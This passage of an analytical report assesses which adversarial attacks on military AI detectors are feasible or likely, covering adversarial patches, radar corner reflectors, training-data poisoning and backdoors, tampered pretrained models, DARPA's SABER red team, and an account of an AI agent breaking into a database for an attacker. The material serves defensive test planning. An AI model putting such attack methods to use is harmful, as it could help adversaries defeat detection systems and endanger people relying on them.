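If painting succeeds 40 percent of the time with an impact of 0.7, and poisoning succeeds 50 percent of the time with an impact of 0.9, their final scores are 2.8 and 1.9. Without the rescaling, they would be 0.67 and 0.045. Painting ranks first either way, but the rescaling would change the order if poisoning succeeded 80 percent of the time. Poisoning would then score about 3.0 with the rescaling, above painting's 2.8, but only 0.07 without it, far below painting's 0.67. The rescaling also makes scores hard to compare between systems, because the easiest attack gets a feasibility of 1 even on a system where every attack is very difficult.

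FRAME is capabilities-based, although its formula includes likelihood. Shapira and colleagues define this as the "likelihood of successfully executing the attack", meaning the chance that an attack works if somebody tries it. None of the 33 questions is about whether the chosen attacker wants to try. To get a full likelihood-consequence score, a team would have to multiply each result by the probability of an attempt. If analysts thought the enemy had a 10 percent chance of trying painting and a 30 percent chance of trying poisoning, the scores would become 0.28 and 0.57, and the order would reverse.

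The researchers tried the tool on six working systems, which scored customer reviews, detected malware in email, ranked image quality, judged product relevance, steered traffic in a mobile network and directed satellite beams. The researchers do not describe any of the six as military.

The assumed attacker on the review system could pose as a buyer and submit reviews. The highest-scoring attack, at 5.98, was to submit many versions of a review and see which ones the site ranked highest. Practicing on a substitute model came second at 5.59. Attacks that slowed the system down and an attack that copied the model all scored below 3.

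The researchers then recalculated the ranking, assuming the owner had retrained the model on examples of such attacks. Published results suggested that retraining would cut the success rate of the top two attacks to 30 percent, which lowered their scores to about 1.8 and 1.7. The slowdown attacks, which retraining did not affect, moved to the top. This illustrates Davis's warning about probabilities that depend on one's own preparations. A test team that never updates its ranking may keep testing a weakness that the engineers have already fixed.

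Some of the software's features would need care in military use. If the owner answers that users see only the model's final decisions, the software sets the score of every white-box attack to zero. That suits a website whose model stays on a guarded server. But a drone can crash in enemy territory with the model on board, so an owner who described only normal use would remove the attacks that become possible after capture. The success rates also come from published research, and 56 percent of the publications concern computer vision. The researchers found that digital attacks succeeded more often than physical ones in every field, which suggests that laboratory results may be a poor guide to how well a painted truck would fool a model.

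The evidence that FRAME ranks attacks correctly is weak. A language model extracted the database from research papers, and when the researchers checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy was 0.8. To judge the rankings, they showed the top attacks to the people who had filled in the questionnaires and asked whether they agreed. Three experts also discussed each case and rated the tool's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the experts saw the tool's answers before giving their opinions, which makes agreement more likely. A better trial would have had them rank the attacks before seeing the tool's list, or carried out high-ranked and low-ranked attacks on the same system and compared the damage.

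## Which attacks on military AI could an adversary carry out?

A test team that follows a capabilities-based rule needs to know which attacks its adversary could carry out, and only experiments can show this. A pattern that hides a truck in tests on a researcher's computer may do nothing once a soldier has printed it and a drone has filmed it from high above. The set of feasible attacks also changes as cameras, models and attackers' tools improve.

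### RAND's experiments on hiding a vehicle

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues made an early attempt, for the RAND Corporation, to determine which attacks an adversary could carry out. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic. Software scans all three feeds, and people review whatever it flags. The enemy wants the software to miss the vehicle. The researchers assumed that the enemy had not broken into the US network, because an intruder there could do much more damage than altering a few pixels would.

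Their first experiment measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of things such as cars, dogs and ships. It labeled 73 percent of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it by altering every pixel of each picture, and compared attackers with five different amounts of information about the model.

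| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Without the parameters, the attacker had to train a substitute model and design the attack against that. The attack usually fooled the real model too. When the researchers blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the real model's accuracy under attack rose only from 18 to 20 percent.

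Secrecy helped the defender by about ten percentage points, far too little to make the classifier usable. The result may not apply to a drone detector. Zhang and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 pictures are so uniform that any two models trained on them are alike. An army building a substitute for the detector would have to collect its own aerial footage, probably with a different camera over different ground. The attacker in this experiment could also edit every pixel, which a truck crew cannot do.

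The second experiment removed that access. The researchers drove a Jeep with printed patches through high desert and dense foliage while a photographer filmed it with a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the three object detectors used on the video. When they pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. In the field, the patches disrupted detection only when the drone was below about 100 feet. Above that height, the camera could not capture the patterns clearly.

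Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft might watch. They extrapolated this from one camera and a few patches. The detectors were also used outside their training. Two had been trained on satellite images of towns and cities, and one often classified the Jeep as a building.

### Exposed every 3.3 seconds?

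Zhang and colleagues added that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would leave a moving vehicle exposed once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second, a patch that fails in one frame out of 100 fails on average every

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 seconds.

This figure assumes (in an endnote) that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. That is unlikely, because the truck, the drone and the sun hardly move in a thirtieth of a second, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next.

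If conditions instead stay the same for a while and then change completely, and the patch has a 1 percent chance of failing each time, the vehicle's prospects depend heavily on how long each set of conditions lasts.

| Conditions change every | Average wait between failures | Chance of crossing open ground for a minute unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 3.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
| Second | 100 seconds | 55% |
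| 10 seconds | Nearly 17 minutes | 94% |

These simplified cases show that RAND's figure greatly understates the chance of hiding a vehicle during a short dash. But correlation also hurts the attacker. When the patch fails, it fails for a full one or ten seconds, giving the software many consecutive frames to locate the vehicle. Over an eight-hour day, even the truck with the best odds in the table would be exposed about 29 times. The 99 percent success rate is also hypothetical. RAND's better evidence against patches is that they stopped working as the drone climbed.

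Zhang and colleagues studied only attempts to hide objects, leaving out decoys because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference. The omission matters because a hiding pattern has to work in nearly every frame, while a decoy that fooled the detector in only 1 percent of frames would produce a false alarm every 3.3 seconds at the 30 frames per second RAND assumes. Software that waits for several detections in a row would reject most of these, and engineers could retrain the model on any decoys they found. Still, an attacker who cannot hide a truck may be able to overwhelm an analyst with false detections.

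### Radar and radio

Imaging radar, or synthetic aperture radar, builds a picture from radio echoes as the sensor moves, and works at night and through cloud. An attacker can interfere with the radar using corner reflectors, three-sided metal objects that bounce its pulses back toward the sensor. Even a reflector one foot wide shows up as a large bright spot.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a reflector at the center of each vehicle in a set of radar images. The detector's average precision, which reflects whether it finds each vehicle and identifies it correctly, fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. After the researchers retrained the detector on images with centered reflectors, its score recovered to 56 percent. An enemy could therefore expect the tactic to work only until the defender noticed it and retrained. The researchers also thought it a poor tactic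 because a cluster of bright spots invites closer inspection with a camera.

The radio experiment targeted software that identifies people by their voices. Before any attack, it recognized Mandarin speakers 82 percent of the time. A sophisticated attack that adds imperceptible noise to a recording lowered this to 70 percent. Ordinary static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers had aimed the sophisticated attack at transcription software. But the crude methods require no knowledge of the model, so a test team that lists only attacks from machine-learning papers will miss some of the easiest ones.

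Zhang and colleagues recommended combining several sensors, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar, but their own case study shows that this is not enough by itself. In 2018 an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the last 5.6 seconds its software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movements. An attacker who can make a detector switch between labels might cause a similar failure in badly designed software.

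### Newer experiments from the air

Two field experiments in 2026 tested printed patterns again, with different results. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put a sheet of printed paper about 1.2 by 0.8 meters on car roofs. They filmed the cars from about 40 meters (130 feet) up and from a drone at about 60 meters (200 feet), both well above RAND's limit.

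From 40 meters, the patches cut the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present to between 20 and 34 percent of its level without a patch. From 60 meters, the results varied more, from 21 percent in one test in the shade to 75 percent in one in the sun. Strips of pattern laid around the car reduced the detector's confidence most in digital tests, but on a real street they reduced it less than the roof patch did.

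The experiment adds to the attacks an adversary could feasibly carry out, though by less than these figures suggest. Woo and Lee had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which they acknowledge is not the most recent model. In the field, they measured the detector's confidence, and a drop in confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the software's threshold for reporting a detection. Some of the drop may also come from just covering the roof. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and the designed pattern cut it to 6 percent.

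Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to separate the effect of a decal's pattern from the effect of covering the roof by comparing every decal with a control of the same size. They also restricted their designs to colors their own printer could produce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colors. In simulation, none of the four object detectors they attacked did more than 2.6 percentage points worse with the designed decal than with the control. Some models that label an image pixel by pixel were more vulnerable.

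When Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals in the real world, they detected no effect. Their data put an upper limit of 13.3 percent on the success rate, and the simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the experiment was too small to tell whether the attack had failed or worked as predicted. They also cite earlier work by Du and colleagues, whose patches on and near cars did fool an overhead detector.

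Part of the disagreement comes from how much of a pattern the camera can see. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

*ρ* = *Rg* / *s*,

where *R* is the number of dots across the pattern, *s* is its width in meters, and *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers. With 256 dots, a two-meter decal and pixels that each cover 5.6 centimeters, *ρ* is about 7. Each pixel blends a block seven dots wide, and the camera records the whole decal as only 36 pixels across.

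Altitude therefore matters only through its effect on *g*. A lens with twice the magnification gives roughly the same view from twice the height, so RAND's 100 feet is not a general limit. A test team should work out how many pixels a truck roof fills in its own drone's video. A sharper camera is a trade-off for the defender, because it gives the detector a better view of both the truck and the pattern on it.

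Research on radar attacks has reduced what the attacker needs to know, but the attacks have been tested only in simulation. Earlier simulations assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *SAIPAS* and searched for arrangements of reflectors that work from a range of angles. With four reflectors and full knowledge of the model, they fooled a common radar recognition model 69.1 percent of the time. They report that nobody has published a validated test of such an attack with a real radar in flight.

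Lemeire and colleagues also see less need for subtlety than RAND did, because people find radar images hard to read and leave much of the work to software. Which view is right depends on how the defender checks the images. Analysts who look only at what the recognition software flags may never see the reflectors, but the reflectors will reveal the vehicle if a simple program also searches for unusual bright spots, as Zhang and colleagues suggested. Retraining might also be harder against an enemy who keeps changing the arrangement, since RAND retrained its model only on a single reflector in a fixed position.

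### Poisoned data and the supply chain

An adversary who poisons training data can avoid the problems of distance and printing for much of the attack, but the attack works only if the engineers train on the planted data. Smith and Ingram cite 2023 research in which attackers created a backdoor by changing only the labels. In the drone example, a bribed labeler could do this without editing any frames.

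The number of poisoned examples determines how many people and how much time the attacker needs. Suppose planting a backdoor required poisoning 1 percent of a 40,000-frame training set, or 400 frames. One labeler might handle that many in a few days. An army that staged vehicles under the drone's flight path could fill 400 frames in about 13 seconds at 30 frames a second. But engineers would probably discard most of the near-identical frames, and if they kept one per second, the vehicles would have to stay in view for nearly seven minutes. The 1 percent is invented, but a team could find the figure for its own detector by retraining it on increasing numbers of poisoned frames and checking when the backdoor appears.

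The attacker also cannot be sure the planted frames will reach the model. The drone has to film the scene, and the engineers have to choose the footage and label it the way the attacker expects. Each step lowers the chance of success, and the attacker may never learn which one failed.

Tampering with software or a pretrained model avoids most of those steps. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and that others were still turning up a year later. In late 2022, attackers distributed a package that impersonated a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and copied sensitive data from the machines that installed it. These were ordinary malicious programs, so they show that an outsider can get a file onto developers' computers, but not that an outsider can plant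 a working backdoor in a vehicle detector. Engineers can defend against such attacks by checking digital signatures and opening new models on isolated machines. A valid signature shows only that nobody changed the file after the supplier signed it, so it doesn't protect against a malicious supplier.

The table below applies this evidence to the drone detector. The last three rows involve more extrapolation, because the research behind them did not use military detectors.

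| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Resources | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern | The truck's roof | Full knowledge of the model in the tests; a substitute might do | A graphics card and a large printer | Mixed results in the field |
| Reflectors, if the drone carries imaging radar | The truck and the ground around it | Full knowledge of the model in the strongest result | A few metal reflectors | Simulation |
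| Staged scenes | Ground that the drone films | The flight path and how engineers choose frames | Vehicles and time | Poisoning works in laboratories; the route is plausible |
| Changed labels | A labeler or a labeler's account | The labeling rules | A bribe or a break-in | Laboratory |
| Altered pretrained model | A file that the engineers download | Which model they will choose | Skill to alter it without spoiling it | Laboratory backdoors; real malware in shared models |

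### SABER

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is trying to replace some of this laboratory evidence with field tests. According to *SABER*, the official page for DARPA's program Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in practice in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". Woo and Lee's experiment does not contradict this, because they chose the cars, the detector and the flights themselves.

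DARPA's SABER program is building a red team to attack ground and air vehicles that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the program manager's presentation to prospective contractors, marks eight places where an attacker could interfere, from the scenery that a sensor records to the live feed into the finished model. The red team may combine physical objects, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare.

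By combining attacks, an adversary could do more than a list of single attacks suggests. In the planned drone exercise, for example, the red team may use jamming to cut off human control, so that the drone has to rely on its AI, and then manipulate what its sensors receive. A pattern that would not fool an attentive operator might work once the operator has lost the video.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team will run experiments with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last of which apparently means almost no access. RAND compared attackers with different levels of knowledge using tiny pictures, and these experiments would extend that comparison to real vehicles. One contractor asked whether the team running the vehicles would definitely train on data that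 the red team had poisoned. DARPA answered that it would test poisoned data pipelines but gave no guarantee, and a real attacker would have no guarantee either.

Bastian proposes to score the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (θ_P × *P* + θ_T × *T* + θ_C × *C*).

Here *P* is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each measured on a standard scale, and the three weights add up to one. A lower *P* means more damage, so a better attack has a higher *R*.

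Suppose the weights are equal. An attack that cuts a vehicle's speed to 20 percent of normal but is slow and expensive (*T* = 0.9, *C* = 0.7) scores 1.7. An attack that cuts the speed only to 50 percent but is quick and cheap (*T* = 0.2, *C* = 0.2) scores 3.3, so it ranks higher although it does less harm. For the drone exercise, the presentation gives the mission failure rate as the measure of performance under attack, which would make a successful attack score worse. Bastian presumably meant the success rate.

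Like FRAME's scores, this one is capabilities-based, because it doesn't account for whether any adversary wants to carry out the attack. One of Bastian's charts shows a "feasibility boundary" around the combinations of damage, time and cost that a red team can achieve. But a single score can hide which adversaries could carry out an attack, which is what a test team most needs to know. An attack that takes six months may be too hard for a militia but easy for a state, so the team should consider time and cost separately before combining them.

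DARPA announced the program in March 2025, and contractors joined in 2026. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of an official notice, records a February 1 award of about $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

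The schedule in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* allows four months for planning, nine for exercises with ground vehicles and nine for exercises with drones. If the schedule began with the February award, the drone exercises will run from about March to December 2027. The public may learn little from them, because much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication. The program does not cover generative AI, the kind used in chatbots.

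### AI tools and the attacker's skill

Some attacks are difficult mainly because they take expertise, and AI tools are reducing how much is needed. Bastian wants SABER to lead to a software agent that takes a description of an AI system and recommends ways to attack it. DARPA intends the agent for its own testers, but an adversary could build a similar one. Zhang and colleagues noted that researchers publish most new attacks on AI openly, so an adversary's agent would have many published attacks to learn from.

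AI can now help with most of the work that RAND expected to slow down an attacker without inside knowledge. The attacker has to gather images, label the objects in them, train a substitute model and design a pattern against it. Vision models can draw many of the labels automatically, and coding agents can write and correct the training programs. The equipment can also be modest. Woo and Lee ran all their experiments on a workstation with one consumer graphics card. A test team should therefore no longer assume that an army without machine-learning specialists is unable to design its own pattern.

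This is an inference from the tasks, because none of these experiments measured how much AI tools help a beginner. A direct trial would give two groups of ordinary engineers the same detector, allow only one group to use AI agents, and count how many of each group's patterns still worked when a drone flew over them.

AI tools help attackers less when the obstacle is physical. They cannot make a truck roof take up more pixels in an image or get a vehicle onto a road that the enemy controls. They could make a larger difference to hacking if they help intruders reach the contractor's network. RAND left such intrusions out of its study.

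Defenders can use the same tools to retrain a model faster, but they first have to notice the attack, and a detector that misses a truck raises no alarm. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a software update might take hours to deploy, while the time needed to detect an attack varied widely and depended partly on luck. A test team should therefore record why it left each attack out of the feasible set, and reconsider first those it excluded because the adversary lacked the skill.

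## Which attacks is an adversary likely to attempt?

Even a careful list of feasible attacks includes some that nobody will ever try. An army that could poison a contractor's training data may find it easier to hide its trucks in a barn. The argument for testing by likelihood is that a team with a fixed budget should find out what attackers do and spend its money testing those attacks. Most of the evidence comes from companies, which have dealt with hostile users for decades, and some of it applies poorly to war.

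### When a robust model is worth its price

Raff and colleagues quantified the argument for organizations deciding whether to pay for a robust model, one that an attacker cannot reliably fool. Training such a model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. The robust model also usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because it ignores weak clues that improve accuracy but that an attacker could exploit. The organization therefore accepts both drawbacks whether or not anyone attacks the model, but benefits only when someone does.

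Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *z* the accuracy that engineers lose by making it robust. A share *p* of all inputs is hostile. An ordinary mistake costs *c*ₙ, and a mistake on a hostile input costs *c*ₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that none fools the robust one, which still makes its usual share of mistakes on hostile inputs. The expected cost of errors is the same for both models when

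*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*).

Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* / [*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*].

The simplified equation printed in the paper is missing a *z*, apparently a misprint, so it is safer to start from the full one.

Suppose that the drone detector is right 95 percent of the time and that 1 percent of its images are hostile. If both kinds of error cost the same, *z* is 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. The Air Force should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so a robust detector would have to be right at least 94.05 percent of the time. If a hostile error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the figure is

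*z* = (100 × 0.01 × 0.95) / (0.99 + 100 × 0.01) ≈ 0.477,

or about 48 points. The result depends just as heavily on how common attacks are.

| Share of images that are hostile | Accuracy worth giving up if errors cost the same | Accuracy worth giving up if hostile errors cost 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.9 points |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 points | 48 points |
| 1 in 10 | 9.5 points | 87 points |

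An attack that is 100 times rarer than another but does 100 times the damage justifies roughly the same sacrifice, as in an ordinary likelihood-consequence score.

The table leaves out the cost of training. If both kinds of error cost the same amount *c*, and the extra training costs *D* per image, robustness pays only when

*c* > *D* / (*pA* − *z*).

With 1 percent of images hostile, a robust detector that lost half a percentage point of accuracy and cost an extra 10 cents per image would be worth buying only if each error cost more than about $22. If it lost 0.95 points or more, it would not be worth buying however much each error cost. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models yet.

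### What this implies for weapons

The conclusion is much weaker for weapons, because errors caused by an attack can do far more harm than ordinary ones. In the paper's example, a bank can often recover money it lent by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. An ordinary error by the drone detector might miss one truck in a convoy, whereas an enemy would probably save its best camouflage for a missile launcher. If an error caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, attacks on 1 percent of the images account for about 95 percent of the ordinary model's expected losses.

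The formula compares only two models and leaves out the option of switching both off, so it does not show that the Air Force should field a detector that is right 47 percent of the time. It also assumes that every attack on the ordinary model works. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time. If a third of attacks succeed, the break-even falls by two-thirds, to about 16 points when hostile errors are 100 times as harmful as other errors and 0.3 points when they are equally harmful.

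For a military system, the hostile share is the hardest number to estimate. It may be close to zero for years and then jump in the first week of a war. The Air Force buys the detector for use in war, so an analyst should estimate the wartime share and treat peacetime separately.

The paper makes an exception for governments, because their adversaries include states with the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. In the past cases it reviews, robust models were most useful when an intruder had already stolen the data or the model, or when customers received a copy of the model and could take it apart. When a drone crashes in enemy territory, the Air Force is in much the same position as a company whose customers have a copy.

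Building a robust model also costs much more than testing an ordinary one, and testing does not reduce the detector's accuracy. An attack too unlikely to justify a robust model may therefore still justify two days of flying. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend red-team analysis and regular checks on a sample of a model's predictions. Their argument does apply to tests in one respect, because test days are scarce. A team that spends a day flying over patterned netting cannot spend that day testing the contractor's network.

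### What attackers have done so far

The strongest support for choosing tests by likelihood comes from studies of real attackers, who seem to prefer simple methods. Attacks in research usually use gradients, which tell an attacker how to change each pixel of an image to increase the model's error. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that involved gradients or the finely altered inputs that researchers call adversarial examples.

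They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognize phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

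This is good evidence that old tricks still trouble modern detectors, but the study could easily have missed a sophisticated attack because the researchers examined only pages that had left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector confident that a page was safe, the experts would never have seen that page. Apruzzese and colleagues carefully answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

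Their explanation is that an attacker chooses whichever way of reaching a goal takes the least money and effort, and fooling the model is seldom the goal itself. At Facebook, for example, a spammer has to get past several layers of filters, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. A truck crew faces a similar problem if an analyst is also watching the video, since a pattern that fools the detector might draw the analyst's attention. Raff and colleagues make the same point about a hat with a printed pattern that defeats face recognition, since anyone who sees it can tell that the wearer is hiding something.

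Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, the inputs the attacker tries on the model. Apruzzese and colleagues show that this leaves out the attacker's time and expertise. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both relied entirely on what they already knew about phishing. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time. A test team that ranks attacks by likelihood should therefore be wary of relying on research papers to estimate what an attack requires.

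Raff and colleagues sort attacks by how realistic they are as threats to the average company. They consider evasion realistic when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model, and poisoning unrealistic. They think companies can mostly solve model theft with existing tools. They regard white-box attacks as impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. For instance, an intruder who could secretly alter a patient's scan to fool a diagnostic model could more easily change the medical record.

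The authors based these ratings partly on their own judgment, and they warn that a particular attacker might find an "impractical" attack worthwhile. They also reviewed eight supposedly real cases, drawn mainly from MITRE's ATLAS catalog. Researchers had carried out several of them without malice. In the clearest crime, thieves obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face-recognition check at a Chinese government tax office, a method that didn't require them to calculate gradients.

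### Counting incidents

The totals in larger surveys, which seem to show many more attacks, depend on what the researchers count. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, studied 89 "real-world" attack scenarios. They list 60 from the AI Incident Database, 15 from ATLAS and 13 from research literature, which adds up to only 88. A later study by the same two researchers and two others, *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025), counted 93 threats, with 12 from the same incident database, 26 from ATLAS and 55 from literature.

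More than half of the threats in the second study therefore come from research papers and may never have happened to anyone. The number from the incident database fell from 60 to 12 in three years, probably because the researchers changed what they counted, since past incidents do not disappear. Apruzzese and colleagues had searched the same database for one narrow class of attack and found none. All three results can be correct. But a test team that estimated likelihood by treating the 93 threats as observed attacks would mostly be measuring what researchers like to publish.

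Recent papers report that real attacks on models are rare. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents involving AI agents, finds few documented cases and says that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that an outsider normally cannot query a model that detects network intrusions or access its gradients, but can still make simple changes to network traffic without knowing anything about the model.

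Both papers, Raff and colleagues, and Smith and Ingram all cite Apruzzese and colleagues for their claims about real attackers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it goes back to one group's work, presented in February 2023. A new search of incident records would be more useful than another paper citing that work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* still recommends preparing for attacks on the model because the harm could be large, which is closer to the capabilities-based rule.

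### New tools and old weaknesses

Attackers who have recently gained powerful AI tools have mostly used them on familiar weaknesses. On November 24, 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The attackers were using software designed for red teams, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The officials said that the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheap to run, but that none of the weaknesses was new and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

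An attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina shows how little skill an attacker with an AI agent can need. The attacker named the target and told the agent to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC as saying that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to".

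The NCSC was describing attacks that use AI, so its finding doesn't directly measure how often anyone attacks an AI model. But when AI made attacks easier, attackers appear to have attacked more often rather than tried something more sophisticated. For the drone detector, this makes an ordinary break-in at the contractor more likely than it was a year ago. A team following the threat-based rule would therefore have good reason to test the contractor's network before it tested an elaborate backdoor.

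The same episode shows how quickly an estimate of likelihood can go out of date. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that when the NCSC published its annual report on November 3, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the rise. The attacks had been increasing since September, so a test plan based on the public record in October would have missed them.

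AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Analysts have traditionally identified groups partly by the malicious software they reuse. Some told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which weakens that method. This is a bigger problem for threat-based planning than for capabilities-based planning.

The ranking also changes as defenders fix weaknesses. If the contractor fixes its network, an intruder has to find another route. Raff and colleagues expect that if an organization improves only its ordinary security, an attack on the model will eventually be the easiest one left. Davis warned that the likelihood of a war also depends partly on the defender's own actions.

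### Decoys, camouflage and jamming in war

How criminals steal passwords is weak evidence of how an army would hide its trucks. Wartime practice is better evidence, and it also favors crude methods. In 2022 Ukrainian forces deployed wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Russia fired cruise missiles at some of them. The copies had to fool people watching drone video, so they were not attacks on a machine-learning model. But an army that already builds decoys for human observers has the means and the will to use them against a machine-learning detector.

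A second case is closer to the drone example. In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tires laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Some observers thought the tires were meant to protect the aircraft from small exploding drones. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave tires on a plane's wings as an example of what makes it hard for image-recognition software to identify the plane. The Russians may have intended both. Either way, the method costs almost nothing and requires no knowledge of the model.

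Both sides in Ukraine also jam the radio links and satellite navigation that drones rely on, which makes attacks on recognition software more likely in the longer run. A drone that loses contact with its operator is useless unless it can find its target on its own, so jamming gives manufacturers a reason to put recognition software on board. As drones come to depend on that software, an enemy gains more by fooling it.

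For the drone detector, this evidence puts tires, netting, mud and wooden trucks high on a list of likely attacks. It is less informative about computer-designed patterns, which an army might not bother with while ordinary netting works. But the economics of a printed pattern differ from those of a phishing page. Once one team has designed the pattern, thousands of crews can use it for about the price of any other printed sheet, so an attack that looks expensive in a laboratory could be cheap for an army. To use made-up figures, if the design cost $100,000 and an army printed 1,000 sheets, the design would add $100 to the price of each.

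Intelligence analysts can also look at what an adversary buys, how it trains and what its officers publish about defeating enemy AI. Published writing is the weakest evidence of the three, because an article in a military journal may express only one officer's idea, and the officer may have written it partly to impress foreign readers. Exercises in which troops practice against recognition software would be much better evidence of intent, because they take time and money.

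### Why an empty record is weak evidence

There is little public evidence that anyone has used a designed pattern, a poisoned data set or a backdoor against a military detector. A team could take this as a sign that such attacks are unlikely, but how much it should lower its estimate depends on how probable the same lack of evidence would be if the attacks were happening.

Suppose that an analyst thinks it equally likely that an enemy is secretly attacking every military detector it can reach or attacking none. Only three such detectors are in use, and each attack has a 20 percent chance of becoming public. If the enemy is attacking all three, the chance that the public hears nothing is

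0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

After seeing an empty record, the analyst should lower the probability of attacks from 50 percent to

0.51 / (0.51 + 1) ≈ 34 percent.

That change matters, but it is too small to justify dismissing the danger. With 20 detectors in use, the chance of silence would fall to about 1 percent, and so would the analyst's estimate. An empty record becomes stronger evidence as armed forces deploy more systems and victims become more willing to report attacks. At present, military secrecy makes it unlikely that an attack would become public. An air force that discovers a backdoor in its targeting software has good reason to keep it secret, and so does the attacker.

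If the enemy is saving the attack for a war, the analyst will see no attack in peacetime whether or not the enemy has prepared one. Seeing none is therefore not evidence either way, and the analyst's estimate should stay at 50 percent. An enemy has reason to wait because using an attack reveals it to the defender. RAND's radar detector recovered after retraining, and an enemy would not want to prompt such a repair in peacetime for a small gain. A criminal who steals passwords earns money every day and has no such reason to wait. This difference is the main reason the record of attacks on companies may understate what a state will do.

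Backdoors are especially easy to misjudge from records of past attacks. The attacker has to plant a backdoor before the war but can keep its trigger hidden until the fighting starts, so backdoors could already be in place even if no one has ever used one. But waiting is risky, because engineers may unknowingly remove the backdoor when they retrain or replace the model. An enemy that waits would therefore prefer methods it can update, such as a camouflage design that it can adjust and reprint.

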